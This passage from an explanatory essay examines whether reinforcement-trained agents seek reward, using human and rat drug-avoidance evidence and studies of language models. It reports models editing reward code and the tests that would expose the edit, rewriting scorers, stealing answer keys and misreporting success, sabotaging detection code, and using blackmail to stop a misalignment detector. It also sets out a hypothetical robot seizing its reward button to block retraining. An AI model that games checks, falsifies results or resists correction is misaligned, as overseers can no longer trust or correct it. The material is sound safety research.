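items. If it could safely spend the first two steps locking the button away, it would put away 8, so the lock is just worth it. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident, it expects about 9.5 items without a lock, and even a lock that took a single step would cost too much. The longer the robot expects to work, the more a lock is worth. Over 1,000 steps with a 1 per cent chance, it expects only about 99 items without a lock and 998 with one that takes two steps.

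An agent would restrict its own future actions to prevent a change in its values if it foresaw the change, judged it by its present values, and expected the risk to do more harm than the precaution. A robot that valued the reward signal itself would instead make sure that nobody could take its reward button away.

The robot could also stop exploring. Many learning agents occasionally take a random action to see what happens, and a robot that does this could hit the button by accident. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2016 that realistic agents may modify themselves to stop exploring, because exploring typically lowers the utility they expect. An agent whose values are supposed to change as it learns more about its goal may also modify itself to stop learning. Avoiding the button during training would also protect the robot's values, since policy-gradient training can reinforce only actions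 the robot takes.

An agent that stops exploring may never discover its mistakes. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact, in a world that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After this happens enough times, the agent never takes that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would not find out.

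A coding agent that gave up permission to edit its tests could no longer cheat by changing them, but it also couldn't repair faulty ones. It would accept the restriction only if it expected the temptation to cheat to do more damage than unrepaired tests.

### Taking the button to keep its values

A lock that keeps the robot away from the button may also keep people away from it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner prompted Turner's original essay, remarked that an AI would probably want to control the button to make sure nobody updated its values in a way it didn't endorse. He described this as seeking power, not reward.

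Suppose people plan to retrain the robot after its third step so that it washes windows instead. If it lets them, it will put away 3 items. If it spends one step taking control of the button and prevents the retraining, it will put away 9. A robot that judges plans by how many items it will put away therefore takes the button, even though it has no interest in pressing it. The same kind of calculation led it to refuse to wirehead, since both choices protect its future cleaning.

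This makes Turner's argument less reassuring. An agent that doesn't care about reward may leave its reward at whatever level its work earns and still take control of the reward channel from its developers. Researchers have reported experiments in which language models acted to preserve their existing values. Developers who ran the honest test described earlier, in which they let an AI set its own reward, could miss this motive if they looked only for a maximized reward. They would also have to check whether the AI had blocked later updates.

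The agent that ignored changes in the grid world wouldn't seize the button, but it also couldn't plan for a correction it knew was coming. Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent tries to optimize the reward function its user intends and treats what the user says and does as evidence of what that function is. Under their assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. Retraining a robot with this design to wash windows would give it useful evidence about what the user wants.

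Such an agent might still pursue the evidence in unwelcome ways, such as by forcefully interrogating its user. It might also ignore a genuine correction if it wrongly judged the correction uninformative. Designers would also have to build this attitude into the agent or find a way to train it. If ordinary training instead produced a robot that simply wanted trash put away, the robot would have a reason to resist the window-washing update as soon as it understood what the update would do.

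## Human drug avoidance as evidence

People also learn partly from reward, yet few want to try heroin, although nearly everyone has heard that it feels extremely good. Turner's comparison between heroin and the trash robot's button relies on this. Human drug avoidance is the most familiar real case of agents that learn from reward, know about a shortcut to it, and choose not to take it.

### The argument in steps

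The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People acquire many of their desires through learning in which the brain's reward system strengthens whatever led to reward.
2. Heroin activates that system strongly, even if the person has done nothing that would normally bring reward.
3. Most people know this, at least roughly, and still don't want to try it.
4. An agent that learns from reward can therefore knowingly decline a shortcut to it.

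The conclusion is only that refusal is possible, so a few clear cases would establish it. In his version, Turner adds that people refuse because they judge addiction by their present values, such as caring about their dogs. He also compares keeping the button away from a robot early in training to keeping cocaine away from young children until they can understand addiction.

In the United States, well under 1 per cent of people use heroin in a given year. This figure exaggerates how often people refuse the drug, because many have never had access to it. It also leaves out alcohol, nicotine and other opioids, which many more people use. A better test would give subjects who already know the drug's effects easy access to it and an alternative, as researchers have done with rats.

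### What rats choose when they have a choice

Hibbard considers Ring and Orseau's delusion box precisely analogous to Olds and Milner's experiments with self-stimulating rats, because in both the agent's action directly increases its reward. In later experiments, rats that could feed for only a short period each day spent that time pressing for stimulation instead, and some starved. These results suggest that an animal with access to its reward channel will use it however much this harms it.

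However, animals in drug experiments usually have little to do besides take the drug. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, a review of this research, reports that the great majority of animals turn away from drugs when experimenters give them other options.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues gave rats two levers. One delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. Each day the rats sampled each lever twice and then chose between them eight times, ten minutes apart. Some rats had only one working lever, to show that rats could learn what each lever did.

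| Levers that worked | Rats | Preference that developed |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine only | 30 | Cocaine, clear by day 11 |
| Saccharin only | 9 | Saccharin, clear by day 7 |
| Both | 43 | Saccharin, clear by day 2 |

Overall, 94 per cent of the rats given a choice between saccharin and cocaine preferred saccharin. They still chose cocaine about 16 per cent of the time, which, together with the samples, came to roughly three doses a day.

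Lenoir and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the rats' preference for saccharin over cocaine. The rats chose cocaine over plain water, so thirst alone didn't explain the preference. They still preferred saccharin when the cocaine dose was raised sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, so the original dose wasn't too weak. Cocaine takes about six seconds to act, so the experimenters delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and the rats still preferred it. When both rewards required eight presses instead of two, the preference for saccharin grew stronger.

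Experience with cocaine had little effect on which lever rats preferred. Of 24 rats that had learned to prefer the cocaine lever while the other lever did nothing, only two still preferred it after ten days with both levers working. Another 11 rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. Their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams, but none preferred cocaine afterwards. However, 11 rats are too few to rule out a sizeable minority that would prefer cocaine. If one rat in ten did, a group of 11 would contain no such rat about 31 per cent of the time. The follow-up study *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* found a few rats that preferred cocaine, and also found that rats readily took it when they had no alternative.

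These rats had tried cocaine and knew how to get more, but they usually chose saccharin instead. Saccharin is itself a kind of shortcut, because sweetness normally signals calories and saccharin has none. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that sweet receptors, which evolved where sugar was scarce, respond to very sweet water with an abnormally strong reward signal. A rat that preferred saccharin may therefore have chosen the larger reward. The rats also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine, but they would do that whether they were pursuing reward or loved sweet things.

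The ranking also depends on how researchers measure it. The review *Sugar addiction* concludes that rodents' motivation for sugar appears less robust than for cocaine or heroin, partly because many experiments first deprived the animals to make them work for sugar.

Company is a more natural alternative to drugs than saccharin is. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes a method from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Yavin Shaham in which a rat learns to respond for access to a rat it lives with, then chooses between that partner and an injection of a drug. *What does a dollar mean to you* summarizes a 2021 study by Marco Venniro and others in which every rat chose company over cocaine every time, except when the experimenters delayed the meeting for a long time or punished the rat for choosing it.

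The result doesn't hold for every drug. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports that rats almost always chose alcohol over another rat, whether or not they knew the other rat and whether they lived in groups or alone. This contrasts with earlier results for methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine, and one tentative explanation in the paper is that alcohol enters the body differently.

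A rat that chooses a companion over cocaine isn't necessarily giving up reward, either. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) identified neurons that became active when rats met younger rats. Other rats worked to stimulate such neurons, which they might not have done if they cared only about company. Social contact thus seems to act through reward circuits too. The choice experiments show that a drug is much less attractive when a good alternative is available, but they can't show whether the rats wanted the alternative for itself or for the reward it brought.

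### Pleasure, desire and the training signal

The comparison with AI works only if heroin acts on something like a training signal. Applied to people, "reward" can mean a feeling of pleasure, a desire for something, or a signal that changes the brain and makes a behaviour more likely. These usually occur together, but they can occur separately.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the motivation to get it. Rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, stop seeking food, yet their faces still show signs of enjoyment when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Conversely, addiction can make a person crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

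Learning is a further matter. Harper's Magazine (2022) describes the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain, as a place where dopamine is released when people anticipate a reward. This would be strange if dopamine were simply pleasure. Many neuroscientists think that short bursts of dopamine carry something close to a prediction error, which measures how much better things are going than the brain expected:

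$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, and $V$ is the brain's estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. Learning then moves the estimate for the earlier situation by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error.

Suppose someone discovers a café where the coffee is worth 1 unit of reward and no further reward follows. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the estimate starts at 0, it rises to 0.3 after the first visit, 0.51 after the second and about 0.66 after the third. As the estimate approaches 1, the error shrinks towards zero. The coffee may taste as good as ever, but further visits barely change the estimate. Pleasure can therefore be strong when this training signal is weak.

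A drug that acts on dopamine directly might disturb the learning process. Suppose that every dose produces an error of at least 0.5, however well the person predicted its effects. The person's estimate would then keep rising by at least 0.15 per dose, or at least 3 after 20 doses and 15 after 100. If a button gave the trash robot 5 units of reward, however, the robot's estimate for a press would stop rising once it reached 5. The robot would have to interfere with the calculation that updates its estimates to reproduce the drug's effect.

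This simple account of drugs is incomplete. It implies that an animal that has taken enough cocaine should choose it over any ordinary reward, but the 11 rats that had taken large amounts for three weeks went back to choosing saccharin.

These distinctions make it less clear what people are refusing when they refuse heroin. They know that it would feel good and that they might get addicted, but hardly any of them have a view about their prediction errors. They turn down both pleasure and retraining, whereas the robot might face only one of these. Its reward signal needn't feel like anything, and pressing the button won't retrain it if its weights are fixed. The human case is most like that of a robot that is still learning from reward and knows that it is.

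### Reasons that a reward maximizer would share

People who avoid heroin often cite illness, arrest, cost and the lives of addicts they have known. A far-sighted agent that cared only about its own total reward would take all of these into account.

Suppose an ordinary day is worth 1 unit of reward and a day with a first dose of heroin is worth 20. A quarter of the people who try it become dependent, which is in the region of survey estimates for heroin, and dependence halves the reward of every later day. Trying the drug gains 19 units today and loses an average of

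$$0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$

units on each day after that. The loss overtakes the gain after 152 days. An agent that plans a month ahead takes the drug, and one that plans a year ahead refuses it, although both care about nothing except reward.

Refusing heroin is poor evidence about what a person ultimately wants. If 99 per cent of people who value things other than reward would refuse it, and 95 per cent of far-sighted reward maximizers would too, then a refusal raises the odds that someone is in the first group rather than the second by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

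The two kinds of agent would choose differently if the drug had no side effects. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, none of them real. A reward maximizer should enter it, but many people say they wouldn't. In the online discussion *why no wireheading*, one participant grants that such a machine would be pleasurable but objects that the person using it would be doing nothing until they unplugged. Many people would also refuse permanent bliss if their friends and family had to be tortured for it, even if they would never know about the torture.

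In a similar thought experiment, a mathematician hopes to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture. She would probably be content to learn that she would solve a different important problem instead. But she would refuse a pill that gave her a false memory of proving the hypothesis, and another that gave her only the good feeling of success. She wants to solve important problems, not just this one, but she doesn't want the feeling alone. This is roughly what Turner's account predicts for someone whose rewards came from real mathematical work.

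These cases distinguish between the hypotheses much better than heroin does, but they are weaker evidence in another way, because nobody has had the chance to enter an experience machine and people may misjudge what they would do if they could.

Some critics of Turner accept that people refuse the machine but think refusing is a mistake. On their view, people try to maximize reward but calculate it badly. A person considering the machine pictures a few vivid outcomes and roughly averages how each one feels. Say she rates a lifetime of bliss at +10 and her family's grief at −15. The average is −2.5, so she declines. But she would not feel that grief inside the machine, so an accurate forecast of her own reward would include only the bliss. These critics expect smarter agents to make fewer such errors and to pursue reward more strictly.

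An opponent of this view points out that many very capable people give up pleasure for the things they hold most dear. He adds that a weak correlation between intelligence and the pursuit of pleasure would prove little. If clever people tended to prefer classical music to K-pop, nobody would conclude that classical music is what everyone really wants. Hedonism also takes some discipline, because a person who wants as much pleasure as possible over a lifetime has to give up a lot of it now for her distant future self. She can evidently care about something other than how she feels at the moment, and she could use the same ability to pursue a goal unrelated to pleasure.

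The central disagreement is whether the woman makes an error by counting her family's grief. If her aim is her own future reward, she does, and better forecasting would correct the error. If she cares about her family, she doesn't, because their grief will be real whether or not she feels it. More intelligence would then make her surer of her refusal. People's present behaviour fits both accounts, so we can't infer from it how a much more capable agent would behave.

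Both accounts also have to allow for the many human motives that compete with a drug, such as hunger, fear, curiosity and the need for company. Doctors use these motives in contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients for staying off drugs, and *What does a dollar mean to you* proposes adding rewards based on what each patient values. The trash robot has a single source of reward, so if it refused the button, it would do so without most of the other motives that help people refuse heroin.

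### People who take the shortcut

Some people try heroin, and some of them become addicted. In late-stage addiction, according to the review *Friend of the Devil*, drugs outcompete natural rewards and steer people away from almost everything else. People in this condition resemble the robot after it has learned to press the button.

Social circumstances affect how much of a drug animals take. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* reports that isolation, disrupted parental care and defeat by other animals generally make rodents take more drugs later, whereas rewarding company can protect even rats that have taken drugs for a long time. *Friend of the Devil* describes rats that took less cocaine when their cagemates had never had any. If people are similar, some of their refusals to take drugs depend on having a tolerable life and sober friends.

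Milder shortcuts are far more common. One of Turner's critics thinks delicious food is a better example than heroin, because it is legal, socially acceptable and everywhere. Restaurants and food companies design meals to taste better than anything our ancestors could get, and people eat far more of them than they need. Lenoir and colleagues mention sweetened diets as one cause of the obesity epidemic. Another critic calls obesity the first real-life example of wireheading, at least in a weak sense, and thinks it shows Turner's view is too optimistic.

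Turner accepts that the example of food slightly raises his estimate that an AI would care a lot about reward, but he replies that most people don't organize their lives around delicious food. The critic notes that people get full, which limits how much reward they can get from eating. Even so, few people make themselves vomit just to eat more, as someone who cared mainly about that pleasure might.

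Diet drinks stimulate the tongue's sweet receptors without supplying the sugar that sweetness once signalled. Many people who would never touch heroin drink them every day, because doing so has few downsides for them and suits their other goals, such as losing weight. An agent with only a slight interest in reward might similarly press a button that gave it reward if this left its work alone, but refuse if it would end that work.

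Direct brain stimulation is closer to the robot's button than food or drugs are. Doctors have reported rare cases of patients with implanted electrodes who stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected the rest of their lives. According to one account of experiments at Tulane University, though, people who weren't depressed didn't do this when given the chance. The electrodes differed in position and effect, and many of the patients were ill, so these cases are weak evidence of how most people would respond, but they do show that some people can behave as Olds and Milner's rats did.

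People tempted by drugs or gambling sometimes act in advance to limit their own later choices. Some heavy drinkers take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink, and some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. Both expect to be tempted and act on what they want beforehand, as the robot does when it locks its button away. Harper's Magazine followed a patient named Fisher as surgeons at West Virginia University prepared to treat his addiction with an experimental implant in the nucleus accumbens, a region of the brain. He was willing to let them alter his reward system so that he would want drugs less.

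The change that people fear from drugs is often less complete than the one in the earlier example, where a single press left the robot wanting nothing but more presses. Addicts often keep other desires, including the desire to stop wanting the drug, and many eventually quit. If an AI's values also changed only partly, it would lose less from one press and have a better chance of recovering.

### An addict with a clear head

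In the University of Oxford's account of Cohen's work, an agent with a photograph glued to its camera might eliminate any real person who could take the photograph away. The agent would remain as capable as before, whereas an addict who can't hold a job or plan a week ahead is a danger mostly to himself and those around him.

This removes one of the best reasons for a reward maximizer to refuse. In the heroin calculation, the agent that planned a year ahead refused the drug only because dependence would halve its later rewards. If the drug didn't reduce later rewards, trying it would gain the agent 19 units, and it would take the drug however far ahead it planned. We therefore can't infer from people's refusal of heroin what a reward maximizer would do with a harmless button.

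Turner's reason would hold even if pressing the button left his robot's mind clear, because it would still change what the robot wanted. Someone who loves her dogs has no more reason to become a clear-headed addict than a confused one, since neither would feed them. She might even prefer to be confused, as she would then be less able to defend the addiction against friends who tried to help. Impairment matters more for an agent that would keep its old values after pressing the button. Impairment would give that agent a reason to refuse, and without it the agent would lose only the time spent pressing.

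Whether an AI agent would still think clearly after tampering with its reward depends on its design. A participant in the online discussion *AGI and Wireheading* suggests that people can't think clearly during an intense high because ordinary thinking involves the dopamine system, and a flood of dopamine interferes with that thinking. Something similar could happen to an AI that compares plans by estimating their reward. If it normally rates one plan at 3 and another at 1, but tampering pushes every rating up to a ceiling of 10, it can no longer tell which plan is better. An agent would avoid this problem if it raised only the reward it received and still predicted accurately how its actions affected that reward. A language model with fixed weights may never use its reward this way. The participant concludes that a wireheading AI might or might not be dangerous.

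He also says that if a machine let him alter the connections in his own brain, he wouldn't turn his pleasure up to infinity. He would probably try to become more like the person he wants to be, or be too frightened to use the machine. His wish to become that person supports Turner, because he is judging a change to himself by his present values. But the fear would be equally sensible for a hedonist worried about breaking the source of all his pleasure.

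### From people to artificial agents

One critic of the heroin argument denies that people are simple reinforcement learners. He thinks they are at least somewhat like agents that can reason about their own learning and recognize a drug as a trap. On this view, people's refusal to take heroin is weak evidence of how a simple learner trained with a reward signal would behave. The reply is that future AI systems may not be simple learners either, so the human evidence would apply to them to the extent that they resemble people.

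If Turner's explanation is right, people refuse heroin because they form attachments before they learn about it and expect the drug to change them. A robot that learned to put away trash and only later discovered the button could be in a fairly similar position. A language model is less similar, because it is trained on text about reward before it receives any, and it often runs with fixed weights, so reward will not change it.

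People have also seen or heard what happens to addicts, whereas an AI in training may never have met another agent that tampered with its reward. One proposal is to test agents in an environment where they can watch similar agents wirehead and see the results. Language models already have a substitute in what people have written about addiction, although a model would still have to conclude that the same thing could happen to it.

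Rates of drug use are a particularly poor guide to how often artificial agents would tamper. People differ in their genes, upbringing and circumstances, so if 1 per cent would take a certain drug, about 100 in a crowd of 10,000 would do so. Ten thousand copies of one AI model have the same weights, so nearly all of them might refuse the same opportunity, or nearly all might accept it. A society can also survive a small minority of addicts, but if Cohen is right about what a sufficiently capable agent would do to protect its reward, even one such agent would be too many.

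An AI that refused to tamper with its reward could still be dangerous. Training might fail to produce an agent that wants reward without producing one that wants what its developers intended. The critic who doubts that people are simple reinforcement learners compares this to a rocket aimed at the Moon with a faulty navigation system, which makes it likely to miss the Moon but not to land on Mars. People who turn down heroin pursue many different goals, and some of them do far more harm than an addict could.

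## What trained models have done to their tests and rewards

Language models resemble the trash robot more than people do, because developers have trained them with reward and then given them many chances to cheat. Researchers have caught them stealing answers, disabling timers and, in a few cases, rewriting the code that scores them. Most of this cheating is specification gaming, but the cases where a model changed the scoring mechanism are better evidence about the button.

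### A curriculum that ended at the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned to game tasks in minor ways would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a version of the language model Claude on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming. An early task rewarded the model for agreeing with the user's politics. A later one gave it a checklist file that it could edit to make unfinished work look finished.

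In the final test, the model had access to the code that computed its reward. It had not trained on this task, so any tampering had to come from what it had learned earlier. The paper reports that the model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In 7 of the 45, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. Turner gives the result as 8 edits in 33,000 trials, a lower figure that may come from these 7 cases. A comparison model that had not gone through the curriculum made no edits in 100,000 trials.

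Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If the comparison model's true rate were as high as 3 in 100,000, it would have had only a 5 per cent chance of making no edits. At that rate, 32,768 trials would produce about one edit, so even 8 would be very surprising.

People who expect agents to seize control of their reward stress that the tampering happened at all. Training in flattery and in falsifying a checklist was enough to make the model occasionally edit reward code, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Even an agent that tampers once in 730 opportunities has about a 75 per cent chance of tampering at least once in 1,000 opportunities. The test also measured only how often the model would make a first edit, before any reward for editing could reinforce it.

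Turner stresses how rare the tampering was. Anthropic had nudged the model towards it step by step, and the reward function was clearly broken, but the model left the function alone in more than 99.8 per cent of trials. He thinks his 2022 essay predicted this.

But we can't tell from the low rate why the model usually held back. A model that didn't notice the reward code, or didn't see what editing it would achieve, would leave it alone just as reliably as one with no interest in reward. Denison and colleagues also found that retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

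### Stealing answers and rewriting scorers

Newer models cheat far more often. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes many examples on software and AI research tasks, mostly from OpenAI's o3. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to time the program. On another task, o3 redefined the test for equality so that its output would match any answer. On a third, it replaced the function that evaluated its code with one that always reported success.

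Copying the scorer's answer is specification gaming, but the other changes interfere with the scoring process. Replacing the evaluator is very similar to overwriting a reward function, the standard example of tampering. But METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on these evaluations. It thinks o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating presumably did bring reward, and carried the behaviour over to tests that looked similar.

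An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of METR's tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of harder AI research tasks, it cheated in roughly 30 per cent of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one of those tasks, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try.

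Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, and o3 said no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably said yes. METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

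| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The table covers only 20 runs per version, too few to show that one instruction worked better than another, but no instruction came close to stopping the cheating. METR thinks the Alzheimer's story would have seemed contrived to o3, so the model might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. People who took METR's tests could earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. But they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

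In many runs of one task, the agent wrote code to read the answers to programming-contest questions, although nobody had supplied them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour. It looks more like a habit that had earned reward before than a plan to maximize this score.

The cases from 2026 that Rogero collects mostly involve getting hold of answers:

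- Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a coding benchmark, often by trying to steal the grading rubric.
- The same model sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online. Anthropic found two successful attempts and sixteen failures.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model review 731 attempts at coding tasks by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out.

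An agent that steals an answer key gets a high score without changing how the scorer works, so these are cases of specification gaming. They don't all involve an intention to deceive. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls such behaviour cheating "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model is capable of. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

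| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. In its examples, the model again stole information. In one, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a secret test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, a low rate of observed tampering could mislead us about a model's goals.

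*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, covers OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. The agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They were interested in the scorer as well as the answers, but their explanations don't show whether they wanted a high score for its own sake or as a way to complete their assigned task.

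Cheating also occurs where there is no test to pass. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found that many agents exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2 per cent of sessions, the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarizes another METR report, which documents 44 incidents inside AI companies, including agents cheating and overreaching.

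It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, found the opposite. None of these trends tests Cohen's argument directly, since he expects agents that can't yet overpower people to behave well when someone is watching.

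### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Learning to cheat can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than it was. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

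When the experimenters asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code about 12 per cent of the time. Rogero notes that training with human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (the inoculation prompting described earlier) largely prevented the misalignment from spreading, although the model still learned to cheat. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, preventing the cheating and making safety training more diverse also worked.

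Attempts to reproduce these findings have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI trained several openly available models on programming-contest problems. The models reliably learned to cheat, but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. Prompts that permitted cheating did not measurably reduce misalignment. When a reader pointed out that one such prompt had the highest average rate of misalignment, the researchers replied that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

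Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got results closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so honest solutions would fail. In the instructions, they hinted at two ways to cheat. The model could hard-code the expected outputs, which is plain specification gaming, or end the program before the tests checked anything. The second is harder to classify because it leaves the scoring code intact but prevents it from checking the solution.

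Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They were also more willing to deceive users, help with harmful requests and frame a colleague for a financial violation. In one test, a model found out that its operators were about to install a system that could detect misalignment from its internal workings, and it had information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the project. The experimenters combined ten such measures into one misalignment score. Cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. Models that had learned the same cheats under instructions that called cheating acceptable scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat.

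In this experiment, adding a sentence or two to the instructions greatly changed what the model learned from being rewarded for the same cheats. This fits Turner's account, in which the effect of a reward depends on the thinking that came before it. But the tests measured deception and blackmail, not reward-seeking, so the two groups of models might have been equally inclined to seek reward, or not inclined to seek it at all.

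Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude before any reward training by having it read about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of any cheating model that had not read the documents. A model's statements about reward hacking can therefore be a poor guide to how later rewards will affect it.

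Other documents had the intended effect. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, two things the model had not previously associated. After learning to cheat, the model gave more answers that favored judging actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat without the documents made little difference.

This makes Turner's worry about self-fulfilling misalignment more plausible. If a model has read that AIs who cheat on tests want reward, rewarding it for cheating might lead it to want reward too. Jose and Stastny did not test this, and their method worked reliably only when it created a new association.

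In the sabotage and blackmail tests, the models interfered with systems meant to catch them. This is close to reward tampering, but those systems did not supply the models' reward. A more likely motive is to avoid correction, as with the trash robot that locked its button away.

### Two scores in a small world

In most real tests, researchers can't easily separate how well an agent did what its designers wanted from how well it scored. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, solve this with an observed reward, which is available to the agent, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text for language models.

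The Tomato Watering game is the one closest to reward tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket to make every plant look watered. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models on it without further training.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
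| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the models got more observed reward than they had earned by watering. But none reached the highest possible observed reward, about 55, so none exploited the bucket fully. The instructions listed the available actions without explaining the goal or the rewards, so the models may not have known that they were falsifying anything.

In another game, Boat Race, an agent should complete laps but can collect reward by going back and forth over one tile. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from about −9 to 22. They don't think ignorance of the goal is the main problem, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without that instruction. Still, the 31-point improvement suggests that ignorance of the goal explains a good part of the Instruct model's failure.

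Good behaviour could also be accidental. In a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it walked straight on to the tile that could interrupt it. It looked willing to be interrupted, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. When the game shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Similarly, an agent that ignores its reward button could be doing so because it doesn't understand what the button does.

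Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, on the observed reward in four of the games. Before training, all of these models had low observed and hidden rewards, with no such gap between the two, but training created one. In Absent Supervisor, the designers want the agent to avoid a shortcut, but penalize it only when a supervisor is present. After training, the most successful 7-billion-weight models had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. For the 14-billion-weight models, the figures were about 40 and 25. Training raised the hidden reward too, but never taught the models to avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

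In Boat Race, the models learned to go back and forth over the same tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden reward, which measures performance on the intended task, ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned an observed reward of up to about 50, but the models never tried it, so training could not reinforce it.

This supports Turner's argument that learners can miss rewards they never come across. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past actions and rewarding more varied output, but none of these fixed the problem. The exploration prompts delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, but the models still settled on it once they found it.

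A language model's knowledge can limit exploration as well as help it. The models immediately recognized an easy source of reward and then stopped looking for a better one. They might have done the same if the easy source had been the bucket, but Çağatan and Zhao did not train any models on Tomato Watering.

### Whether the cheating counts against Turner

When models began to cheat often, Turner drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had been wrong. He then changed his mind, because he regards nearly all of the cheating as specification gaming, which those predictions didn't cover.

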